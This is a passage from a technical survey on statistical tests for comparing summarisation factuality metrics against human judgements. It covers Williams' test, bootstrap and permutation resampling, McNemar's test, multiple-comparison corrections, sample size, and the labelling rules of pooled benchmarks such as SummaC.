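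*Autorubric* (2026) compares two AI research agents on 65 questions. The agents' confidence intervals overlapped, but a paired test on one LLM judge's scores gave p = 0.003. With another judge, p was 0.219, so the result also depended on the judge. *QAFactEval* (2021), which introduced a factuality metric based on question answering, follows Laban and colleagues in comparing confidence intervals. If those were separate intervals for each metric, some of the gains it reports as not significant may be real.

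### The null hypothesis and Williams' test

Let $\rho$ be the correlation a metric would have across all texts of the kind sampled, and $r$ the correlation in the sample. Deutsch and colleagues state the hypotheses for a new metric $X$, a rival $Y$ and human scores $Z$ as

$$H_0: \rho(X,Z) - \rho(Y,Z) \le 0 \qquad H_1: \rho(X,Z) - \rho(Y,Z) > 0$$

This one-sided form suits a researcher who predicted in advance which metric would do better. Choosing the direction after seeing the results doubles the risk of a false positive, so the two-sided form, in which $H_0$ is that the correlations are equal, is appropriate in that case. The p-values for the worked examples below are two-sided.

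Williams' test, from 1959, needs only the three correlations among $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ and the number of texts $n$. Sai and colleagues give the formula as

$$t = \frac{(r_{XZ}-r_{YZ})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{XY})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\dfrac{n-1}{n-3}+\dfrac{(r_{XZ}+r_{YZ})^2}{4}\,(1-r_{XY})^3}}$$

$$K = 1-r_{XY}^2-r_{XZ}^2-r_{YZ}^2+2\,r_{XY}\,r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}$$

The result follows a t-distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. For large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For FactCC and DAE, the formula gives

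$$K = 1-0.10^2-0.20^2-0.16^2+2(0.10)(0.20)(0.16) = 0.931$$

$$t = \frac{0.04\sqrt{2249\times1.10}}{\sqrt{2(0.931)\frac{2249}{2247}+\frac{0.36^2}{4}(0.90)^3}} = \frac{1.99}{1.37} \approx 1.45$$

The same steps for ROUGE-1 and BLEU, which correlate with each other at 0.77, give $t = 2.52/0.89 \approx 2.8$.

| | FactCC and DAE | ROUGE-1 and BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations with human scores | 0.20 and 0.16 | 0.14 and 0.10 |
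| Correlation with each other | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| $K$ | 0.931 | 0.399 |
| $t$ | 1.45 | 2.82 |
| p-value | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.01 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The published correlations are rounded to two decimals, so each gap could be anything from 0.03 to 0.05. Over that range, $t$ would be between 1.1 and 1.8 for the first pair and between 2.1 and 3.5 for the second, so neither conclusion changes.

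A paired test is less likely to detect the advantage of a metric that works in a new way, because that metric probably correlates weakly with older ones. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.04 would require about 2,200 summaries for a pair like ROUGE-1 and BLEU, but about 8,400 for a pair like FactCC and DAE. Graham and Baldwin therefore warn against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly outperform, since this would favour metrics that resemble many others.

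In the metrics competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, a metric wins if no other metric significantly beats it. This can leave many winners. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) counts nine for Chinese-to-English translation in 2017. When Graham and Baldwin tested the metrics from the 2012 competition, the share of metric pairs that differed significantly ranged from 3% for Czech-to-English to 82% for English-to-French. No metric significantly beat BLEU on every language pair.

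The test can also compare scores for individual texts. In *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015) collected at least 15 crowd judgements for each of 840 translated segments. Three metrics tied for first place, with correlations of 0.484, 0.483 and 0.465.

### What the formula assumes

Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores. The scores in FRANK are far from normal, since most XSum summaries share the lowest human score and FactCC gives each one-sentence summary either 0 or 1. A large sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The test also assumes ordinary correlations, so it is unclear whether it applies to a summary-level correlation that averages one correlation per document.

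The larger problem on FRANK is that the summaries may not be independent. The 2,250 summaries come from only 500 articles, with four or five summaries of each. If an article is hard for BLEU but easy for ROUGE-1, its summaries may all favour ROUGE-1. In the worst case, the summaries of one article would together carry no more information than a single summary, and ROUGE-1's $t$ of 2.8 would fall to 1.3. By the standard formula for grouped data, $t$ drops below 1.96 once the summaries' contributions to the gap correlate at about 0.3 within articles. Summaries judged by the same crowd worker may also share that worker's mistakes.

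### The paired bootstrap

Resampling methods avoid the assumption of normality, and they can keep related texts together. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the gap between two metrics would vary if the researcher collected the data again:

1. Draw documents at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
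2. Take all summaries of the drawn documents, with their scores from $X$, $Y$ and the human judges. Both metrics must use the same draw.
3. Calculate the difference $d = r(X,Z) - r(Y,Z)$ on this sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times and sort the values of $d$. The middle 95% form a confidence interval for the gap.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Researchers commonly use the share of values at or below zero as a one-sided p-value.

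The procedure works for any measure, including balanced accuracy. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which presents a factuality metric for plain-language medical summaries, applies it to the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a metric scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) uses the procedure to mark when the best metric in a pooled benchmark is significantly better than the runner-up.

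The number and size of the samples matter. *FactCG* (2025), which introduced a fact-checking model, used 100 samples of 150 items, although most of its test sets have far more than 150. With only 100 samples, an estimated p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02. Small samples also exaggerate how much the gap would vary on the full test set, which makes the test too strict. However, the appendix describing the procedure is titled "T-Test Analysis". If the researchers applied a t-test to the 100 resampled results, the test would instead be too lenient, because drawing more samples can make the p-value as small as they like.

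### The permutation test

A permutation test starts from the idea that if two metrics are equally good, it should not matter which one produced which score. Deutsch and colleagues set out a version for tables of summaries, which in slightly adapted form runs as follows:

1. Standardise the scores of each metric by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Calculate the observed difference $\delta = r(X,Z) - r(Y,Z)$.
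3. For each summary, toss a coin. On heads, swap its $X$ score with its $Y$ score. Leave the human scores alone.
4. Calculate the difference $\delta^*$ from the swapped scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $k$ times. The one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of times } \delta^* \ge \delta}{k+1}$$

Adding one to the top and bottom counts the original arrangement as one of the possibilities and keeps the p-value above zero.

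A little algebra shows what the swaps do when all summaries go into one Pearson correlation. With lower-case letters for standardised scores,

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)\,z_i$$

Swapping a summary's two metric scores reverses the sign of its term, so the test checks whether the terms add up to more than they would with random signs. The swaps also change each metric's standard deviation slightly, but this hardly matters in a large sample. A summary adds nothing to the sum if both metrics give it the same standardised score, however accurate that score is.

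When the metrics' correlations with the human scores are low, $\delta^*$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2(1-r_{XY})/n}$. This is 0.028 for the pair FactCC and DAE, and 0.014 for the pair ROUGE-1 and BLEU. The gap of 0.04 in each pair is therefore 1.4 standard deviations from zero for the first and 2.8 for the second, almost the same as with Williams' formula.

The scores are standardised before swapping because metrics use different scales. If one metric ran from 0 to 1 and the other from 90 to 100, a summary's score after unstandardised swaps would depend mainly on the coin flip. The standard deviation of $\delta^*$ would rise to about 0.042 on a dataset the size of FRANK, and ROUGE-1's lead over BLEU would no longer be significant.

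Permutation tests assume that the two metrics' scores are exchangeable, which is a stronger condition than equal correlation with human judgement. A yes-or-no metric and a continuous one can follow human judgement equally well, but their scores are not exchangeable because they are differently distributed, even after standardising. Simulations are needed to determine which test detects real differences most reliably.

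### Systems, documents or both

Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to resample a table of systems and documents. The methods differ in what they treat as random, so they support different conclusions.

| What varies | Bootstrap | Permutation | A significant result should hold for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Draw documents, keep all systems | Swap all scores for a document together | The same systems on new documents |
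| Systems | Draw systems, keep all documents | Swap all scores of a system together | New systems on the same documents |
| Both | Draw systems and documents | Swap each summary separately | New systems on new documents |

A developer who wants to use a metric on a future summariser needs the last row, while a researcher comparing a fixed set of published systems needs only the first. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, swap whole documents when they compare translation metrics, so their results hold for the translation systems in their data but may not hold for others.

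Many factuality datasets have too few systems for the second row. With four systems, as in FRANK's XSum half, there are only 16 ways to swap whole systems, so the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. Getting below 0.05 requires at least five systems. The bootstrap is also unreliable with four systems, because about a third of the draws contain only two different systems, and a Pearson correlation across two systems can only be 1 or −1.

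Swapping each summary separately avoids the minimum p-value, but for system-level correlation the conclusion in the last row of the table is doubtful. In an extreme case, each metric gives the same score to every summary by a given system. With 100 documents, random swaps exchange about half of a system's $X$ and $Y$ scores, so both of its averages end up close to the midpoint of the original two. The swapped metrics then rank the systems almost identically, and $\delta^*$ is always near zero. Almost any observed gap will look significant, even with five systems, although a different five might have reversed it. Real scores vary more within a system, which weakens the effect, but adding documents strengthens it.

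When texts come in groups, the group is usually the right unit to draw. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew whole images with all their captions and ratings. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues compared programs that check claims in research reports. They drew whole reports because claims in the same report are related, which left only 15 units to draw from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference that accounts for grouping without resampling. For FRANK, the unit to draw would be the article, with separate draws for each of the two news datasets.

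### Yes-or-no labels

When the metrics and the reference labels are all yes-or-no, each text falls into one of four cases: both metrics are right, both are wrong, only metric A is right, or only metric B is right. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, compares pairs of judges with McNemar's test, which uses only the last two cases. Here is an invented example with 500 summaries.

| | B right | B wrong |
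|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 90 |

A is right on 390 summaries (78%) and B on 370 (74%). The 440 summaries on which both are right or both are wrong cannot show which is better. If the metrics were equally accurate, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, uses this exact form of the test. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of 20 or fewer heads in 60 tosses:

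$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{60}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 0.013$$

Now suppose the metrics keep the same accuracies but disagree more often, with 110 summaries that only A gets right and 90 that only B gets right. The gap is still 4 percentage points, but the p-value rises to about 0.18. As with correlations, the same gap is stronger evidence when the two metrics agree more closely.

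McNemar's test compares plain accuracy, and balanced accuracy can favour the other metric, as it did with the LLM judges that Cheng and colleagues tested. Suppose that 450 of the 500 summaries are consistent and 50 are not, and that the 60 disagreements in the first example divide as follows:

| | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent summaries (450) | 38 | 10 |
| Inconsistent summaries (50) | 2 | 10 |

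The difference in balanced accuracy between A and B is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{38-10}{450}+\frac{2-10}{50}\right) \approx -0.049$$

Metric A has significantly higher plain accuracy, but metric B's balanced accuracy is 5 points higher. That 5-point difference is not significant, because its standard error is about 3.4 points. A researcher who reports balanced accuracy should test the difference in balanced accuracy, for example with a paired bootstrap that resamples consistent and inconsistent summaries separately. The smallest difference this test can detect depends mostly on the number of inconsistent summaries.

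### Correcting for many comparisons

When two metrics do not differ, a test with a 5% threshold will still report a difference, a false alarm, one time in 20 on average. Researchers who introduce a metric often compare it with several others, and across seven independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. Pagnoni and colleagues test every pair of ten metrics, and those 45 tests would raise the chance to 90%. Tests that share metrics are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

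The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against even one false alarm but detects more. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the $k$ smallest. With five invented p-values, the three methods accept one, three and four results:

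| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) |
| 0.012 | 0.010 (fail) | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.020 (pass) |
| 0.015 | 0.010 (fail) | 0.0167 (pass) | 0.030 (pass) |
| 0.030 | 0.010 (fail) | 0.025 (fail) | 0.040 (pass) |
| 0.200 | 0.010 (fail) | (already stopped) | 0.050 (fail) |

Researchers must also decide which tests to include when correcting for multiple comparisons. ROUGE-1's lead over BLEU has a p-value of 0.005, which is significant if it was the only comparison planned, but not if it was one of 45, because the Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0011. Deutsch and colleagues corrected separately for each new metric and then for each whole dataset, and only a handful of their results changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects over all pairs, so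 users cannot run many tests and correct only for the ones they report.

Paired tests find few significant differences between good metrics after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared all 528 pairs of 33 image-caption metrics and applied Holm's correction. The eight best metrics on each test set form 28 pairs. On two of the three newest test sets, fewer than half of these pairs differed significantly, and on the third almost none did. One of the three contains 26,122 ratings, but many are repeated ratings of the same caption or ratings of obviously wrong captions, which nearly all good metrics detect.

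In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six language models that answered the same 1,497 questions. The paper similarly concludes that claims about their ranking were reliable only with both paired tests and correction for multiple comparisons.

### Significant gains and useful gains

With enough texts, any real difference becomes statistically significant, however small. For example, *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares two ways of choosing a language model's final answer. On 92 questions, exactly one method was right, with one method right on 63 and the other on 29 (p = 0.0005). But the average gain was small, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 1.15 percentage points.

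ROUGE-1's lead over BLEU on FRANK is probably real, but neither metric is much use for telling which of two summaries by the same system is more factual. If the scores were normally distributed, a metric with correlation $r$ would rank the two correctly with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$. That is 54.5% for ROUGE-1 and 53.2% for BLEU, compared with 50% for guessing. FactCC's lead over DAE is not significant, but the interval for the difference extends to 0.09, so a worthwhile gain remains possible.

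Gao, Sicilia and Shi measure usefulness by how much human annotation a metric saves when people and the metric are used together to compare two systems. Let $D_h$ be the difference between the systems' human scores on a document, and $D_m$ the difference between their metric scores. People judge $L$ documents, while the metric scores a much larger number. The estimate of the true human difference is

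$$\underbrace{\lambda\,\overline{D_m}}_{\text{many documents}} + \underbrace{\overline{D_h - \lambda D_m}}_{L\text{ judged documents}}$$

The second term corrects the metric's bias. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large number of unjudged documents, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D_h)}{L}\,(1-c^2), \qquad c = \mathrm{Corr}(D_h, D_m)$$

An estimate from human judgements alone would have a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(D_h)/L$, so the metric reduces the number of judgements needed by a fraction $c^2$. A metric with $c = 0.40$ saves 16%. In a comparison that would otherwise need human judgements of 1,000 documents, raising $c$ to 0.41 saves only eight more, while raising it to 0.50 saves 90 more. Either improvement could be statistically significant in a large enough test.

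This measure suits only one use of a metric, and Gao and colleagues tested it only on translation. It also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a metric that consistently preferred the worse text would save as much annotation as one that preferred the better. A developer who wants to filter out faulty summaries would learn more from how many more errors the new metric catches at the same false-alarm rate.

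## Simulations of which intervals and tests to trust

Summary scores break the assumptions behind most formulas for intervals and tests, so Deutsch and colleagues ran two simulations on real data to find out which of several methods to trust. They used three sets of summaries with human scores: TAC'08 (58 systems, 48 inputs), SummEval (16 systems, 100 articles) and REALSumm (25 systems, 100 articles).

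### Intervals checked on held-out data

The first simulation randomly splits both the systems and the documents in half. It uses one half of the systems on one half of the documents to calculate a 95% interval for a metric's correlation, then checks whether the interval contains the correlation for the other systems on the other documents. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each method, using Pearson correlation and QAEval, a question-answering metric.

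They compared three versions of the bootstrap with Fisher's method, the standard formula for a correlation $r$ across $n$ systems:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

These are the shares of trials in which the interval contained the held-out correlation:

| Method | TAC'08, system | SummEval, system | REALSumm, system | TAC'08, summary | SummEval, summary | REALSumm, summary |
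|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bootstrap, systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| Bootstrap, documents only | 58% | 70% | 68% | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Bootstrap, both | 82% | 98% | 94% | 92% | 93% | 88% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both systems and documents, because the coverage of the resulting confidence intervals is closest to 95%. Resampling only documents does worst at system level, which suggests that the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty than the choice of documents. Fisher's intervals for summary-level correlation are too wide to be useful, probably because the formula doesn't account for averaging many per-document correlations.

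However, 95% is the wrong target for a confidence interval in this simulation. The held-out correlation is itself an estimate from a small sample. If each half's estimate has standard error $\sigma$, the two estimates differ with standard error $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. An accurate 95% interval extends $1.96\sigma$ either way, so it should contain the other half's estimate with probability

$$P\left(|Z| < \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 83\%$$

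By that standard, Fisher's method did well at system level on SummEval and REALSumm, while resampling both systems and documents gave intervals that were too wide. Resampling both is still better for predicting what a new study of the same size would find, where 95% coverage is the right target. Resampling only documents gives coverage below both targets.

Researchers still use intervals that account for only one source of variation. *FindLink* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human reviewers across 12 systems that answered the same 24 questions. It reports a correlation of 0.958, with a Fisher interval from 0.854 to 0.989. That interval accounts for variation in the choice of systems but not in the choice of questions. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) draws 5,000 bootstrap samples of individual responses. If several responses share a prompt or come from the same model,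 its intervals are probably too narrow.

### Tests on a metric made worse on purpose

To measure how often a test detects a real difference, researchers need two metrics, one known to be better than the other. Deutsch and colleagues made such a pair by comparing ROUGE-1 with a degraded version that used only a random share of each summary's words. They ran 1,000 trials on SummEval and counted how often each test showed the full ROUGE-1 to be significantly better.

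The permutation test that swaps each summary's scores separately detected the difference most often, at both system and summary level. The paired bootstrap that resamples both systems and documents detected it less often, and almost never at system level. Williams' test almost never detected it at either level.

Deutsch and colleagues attribute the failure of Williams' test to low correlations. ROUGE-1's correlation with the human scores was about 0.6 at system level and 0.3 at summary level, while metrics for German-to-English translation at WMT 2019 averaged 0.9. Williams' test found significant differences in 81 of the 231 pairs of translation metrics, but in only three pairs after the researchers shifted all the correlations down to an average of 0.6.

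An invented example with 16 systems shows how this happens. Two metrics correlate with each other at 0.90, and their correlations with the human scores are 0.10 apart:

| | High correlations | Lower correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations with human scores | 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.65 and 0.55 |
| $K$ in Williams' formula | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| $t$ | 2.56 | 1.07 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The gap is the same in both cases, but $K$, which is in the denominator of $t$, is almost six times as large in the second. The second pair would need about 50 systems for the same gap to reach significance.

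This is only partly a weakness of the test. The standard error of a correlation $r$ is roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which is more than three times as large at $r = 0.6$ as at $r = 0.9$. A gap of 0.10 between two moderate correlations is therefore weaker evidence than the same gap between two high ones, and any sound test should reflect that.

The simulation cannot show how often each test raises a false alarm, because it includes no pair of different metrics that are equally good. A test that always declared a difference would have had the highest power, so the permutation test's success does not by itself show that it is reliable. The permutation test did stop detecting differences as the degraded metric approached the full one, but two nearly identical metrics are an easy case. False alarms are more likely when two metrics err in different ways on different systems, because swapping summaries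 one at a time evens out the system averages.

The simulation is a fair argument for using the permutation test on summary-level correlations. At system level, two of the tests rarely detect anything, and the simulation did not measure the third test's false-alarm rate.

### How wide the intervals are in practice

When both systems and documents are resampled, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation runs from 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC'08 and from −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of $\tau$ means that the metric ranks a share $(1-\tau)/2$ of system pairs in the opposite order to the human judges. Deutsch and colleagues put that share at 9% to 54% for SummEval. ROUGE-2 might therefore predict well which of two summarisers people prefer, or do no better than chance, though values near the middle of the interval are more likely than those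 at the ends.

Intervals were narrower and correlations higher on REALSumm than on SummEval. REALSumm's summaries were chosen to cover a range of metric scores, whereas SummEval's were chosen at random, so REALSumm probably contains more pairs that are easy to tell apart.

One cheap way to narrow the intervals is to run the metric on every available document, including those that nobody has judged. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* did this with all 11,490 test articles in CNN/DailyMail instead of the 100 with human scores. The variance of the systems' metric scores fell by about 99%. The effect on the intervals depended on what the bootstrap resampled:

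| Resampled | Narrowing on SummEval | Narrowing on REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 51% | 16% |
| Systems | 1% | 6% |
| Both | 14% | 12% |

The 51% is the least useful of these figures, because it applies to the intervals that did worst in the simulation. For someone using the metric on new systems, the gain is 12% to 14%. Extra metric scores also don't make the human evaluation more reliable. The study estimates that two human evaluations, each with 100 random articles, would produce system rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.80 to 0.85, so they would disagree on 8% to 10% of pairs. Because the correlation was levelling off as the number of articles grew, the study suggests training annotators better instead of just collecting more judgements.

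Like ROUGE, BERTScore does worse on systems with similar scores. Its system-level correlation on SummEval was 0.77 over all pairs but 0.42 over the 20% with the closest BERTScore values. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only about 24 pairs.

### Whether the results apply to factual error

The human scores in these simulations measured overall responsiveness (TAC'08), relevance (SummEval) and how much of a reference summary's content each summary contained (REALSumm), not factual error. The finding that systems matter more than documents may well hold for factuality too, since summarisers differ greatly in how often they make errors. The coverage percentages are less likely to hold.

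Factuality datasets also tend to have fewer systems. Wei (2019) advises using at least five for a system-level correlation, the same minimum as for a permutation test that swaps whole systems. But even with five systems, Fisher's interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.90 is wide, running from 0.09 to 0.99. Splitting FRANK's four XSum systems in half would leave two in each, too few to repeat the simulation.

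The simulations also treat the human scores as fixed, although other annotators would have given different ones. Wei and Jia estimated how much this matters by simulating repeated evaluations. On SummEval, even someone who knew the systems' true quality would disagree with the human ordering of 4.5% of pairs. ROUGE disagreed on 29.6%, and removing the noise from the human labels barely changed this, because noise sometimes makes a wrong prediction look right. Noise hurts a good metric more, since more of its predictions are correct and can be made to look wrong.

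That estimate uses expert ratings averaged over four qualities. Noise would probably matter more for crowd ratings and for consistency alone, where most SummEval systems score above 4.6 out of 5. Simulating new samples of the same annotators' scores also cannot reveal mistakes they all make.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that nearly all bootstrap intervals were too narrow. For paired yes-or-no data, such as whether each of two metrics labels a summary correctly, no version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage even with 100 items.

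For example, suppose that on 5 of 50 summaries metric A is right and metric B is wrong, and that the reverse never happens. The bootstrap only redraws summaries from the sample, so it never draws one that favours B. Its 95% interval for A's lead in accuracy runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. Arawjo recommends a formula by Bonett and Price that in effect adds one summary to each of the two counts, five and zero. Its interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 19 points, which is more realistic for a lead that rests on five summaries. These simulations cover differences in averages, such as plain accuracy, but not correlations or balanced accuracy.

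### Soft pairwise accuracy

A metric can also be scored at system level by pairwise accuracy instead of correlation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human judges order alike. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposes this measure and argues that a translation metric's main purpose is to decide which of two systems is better. The paper acknowledges that when two systems are about equally good, the human ordering is close to random, and a metric may match it by luck.

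Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, try to fix this with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, a permutation test on the human scores gives a one-sided p-value $p^h_{ij}$ for the claim that $i$ is better. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p^m_{ij}$. For $N$ systems, the measure is

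$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

If the human scores give a p-value of 0.45 and the metric's scores give 0.55, they rank the two systems in opposite orders, so ordinary pairwise accuracy counts the pair as a failure. Soft pairwise accuracy gives the metric 0.90, since neither set of scores shows a clear difference between the systems. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, ordinary accuracy gives full credit, but soft accuracy gives 0.72 because the metric's scores are weaker evidence of a difference than the human scores.

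Soft pairwise accuracy also avoids ties. Four systems form only six pairs, so ordinary pairwise accuracy can take only seven values, and many metrics will tie. On WMT's 2022 English-to-German data, 21 metrics had only 11 different scores. Across six sets of translation data, the soft version yielded 31% more significant differences between metrics on average. Its rankings were also more stable when the researchers removed some systems. WMT made it the official system-level measure in 2024.

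Gao, Sicilia and Shi point out that a p-value measures neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real, so they regard soft pairwise accuracy as a heuristic. The p-values also depend on how many texts people judged. With enough texts, every real difference has a p-value near 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy.

They also compared how well different measures separate metrics. Their counts, added up over six translation datasets and 2,821 pairs of metrics, work out as follows:

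| Measure | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|
| Kendall correlation | 59% |
| Spearman correlation | 64% |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | 70% |
| Pearson correlation | 79% |
| Share of human annotation saved | 87% |

All but the last are system-level measures of agreement. A measure that finds more differences is not necessarily right. Pearson's correlation, for example, is sensitive to a single very bad system. Both studies' tests swapped whole documents, so their results may not hold for other translation systems. If a factuality dataset has only four or five systems, no choice of measure can make up for having so few.

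### How many texts people need to judge

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on sample size from crowd annotation of summaries. MTurk workers checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in each machine-written one. This task measures coverage rather than factual error, but it requires similar yes-or-no judgements of small statements. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.75.

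With 50 to 100 articles, a typical size for human evaluations, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two summarisers only if they were more than 5 ROUGE-1 recall points apart. For summarisers 1 to 2 points apart, the chance was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500. By the usual formula, raising the chance from 50% to 80% takes about twice as many articles, or 1,000. The researchers also surveyed 55 summarisation papers from 2022. None of the 39 that included a human evaluation reported calculating how many texts it needed.

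The researchers tested 190 pairs of metrics and found that significant differences were rare between similar metrics and more common when more articles were used. Even with 500 articles and 12 systems, the intervals for system-level correlations were wide. ROUGE-1 scores ranked six of the 11 closest pairs of systems in the same order as the crowd.

For yes-or-no factuality labels, a researcher can estimate the required number in advance. Let $d$ be the difference in accuracy between two metrics and $q$ the share of texts on which exactly one of them is right. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level takes about

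$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(q-d^2)}{d^2}$$

texts. If $d$ is 4 percentage points, that is about 580 texts when $q$ is 12% and about 1,950 when $q$ is 40%. Balanced accuracy usually needs more. In the earlier example with 450 consistent and 50 inconsistent summaries, metric B led by 5 points. Detecting that lead reliably would take about 1,850 summaries, of which 185 would have to be inconsistent. These figures assume correct labels and independent texts, and both label errors and several summaries per article tend to raise them.

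Several studies from 2026 aim to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) has a model rate every text and people rate a subset, and calculates how many texts each must rate to reach a chosen statistical power. The design assigns more human ratings to the kinds of text where the model predicts those ratings poorly. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge whose squared correlation with human scores was 0.4 made each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge with a squared correlation below 0.2 too poor to use.

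The savings depend on using the human labels to correct the judge's bias. Arawjo found that without a correction, tests on judge scores often showed significant differences between systems when there were none. On five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, a level that many researchers would call almost perfect. A plausible reason is that when a judge's scores have little random noise, even a small bias in favour of one system produces a low p-value. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

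## Benchmarks that pool many annotated datasets

Few annotated datasets contain enough texts, from enough systems, to show which of two good metrics is better. Since 2021, researchers have therefore pooled existing datasets into larger benchmarks. These cover more kinds of text and error, but annotators of the original datasets seldom answered the same question. Researchers must therefore convert ratings, marked passages and lists of error types into one kind of label, and how they do this can change which metric ranks highest.

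### SummaC and its labelling rules

Laban and colleagues built SummaC from the six largest datasets of consistency judgements on news summaries. They labelled each summary either consistent or inconsistent, using a different rule for each dataset:

| Dataset | What annotators provided | Consistent if | Test summaries | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | Pairs of a correct and an incorrect summary | It was the correct one | 400 | 49.8% |
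| XSumFaith | Marked passages of unsupported or contradicted text | No passage marked | 1,250 | 10.2% |
| Polytope | Eight error types | None of five "accuracy" errors | 634 | 6.6% |
| FactCC | A yes-or-no label | Labelled consistent | 503 | 85.0% |
| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Every annotator gave 5 | 850 | 90.6% |
| FRANK | Seven error types | Most workers found no error | 1,575 | 33.2% |

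The SummEval rule is so strict that a summary the three experts rated 5, 5 and 4 counts as inconsistent, just like one they rated 1, 1 and 1. *TRUE* (2022), which introduced another pooled benchmark, states the same rule for SummEval but labels 81.6% of summaries consistent. SummaC's copy of the dataset has 100 more summaries, too few to explain the gap, so at least about 130 summaries must have different labels in the two benchmarks.

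On Polytope, the best-scoring metric depended on the labelling rule. Polytope's five accuracy errors include omitting important content, which is not a factual error by the usual definition. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, which introduced the AggreFact benchmark, later counted summaries with additions, omissions or repetition as consistent. The table shows balanced accuracy under both rules. QuestEval is a question-answering metric that generates questions from the article as well as the summary, so omissions lower its score. SummaC-ZS is Laban and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence entailment metric, and SummaC-Conv adds a small trained layer that uses all the sentence scores instead of only the highest.

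| Metric | SummaC's rule (634 summaries) | AggreFact's rule (the 450 from older systems) |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| DAE | 62.8% | 77.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.7% | 79.1% |
| SummaC-ZS | 62.0% | 80.2% |

QuestEval fell from first place to last among the trained metrics. The columns cover slightly different sets of summaries, but SummaC-ZS was also far ahead of QuestEval on the other 184.

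### What SummaC found in 2021

Laban and colleagues used a validation set to choose a threshold for each metric on each dataset, then measured balanced accuracy on a separate test set. Where a dataset had no published split, they put even-numbered summaries in one set and odd-numbered ones in the other. Summaries of the same article could therefore end up in both sets, though this matters little when fitting only a threshold.

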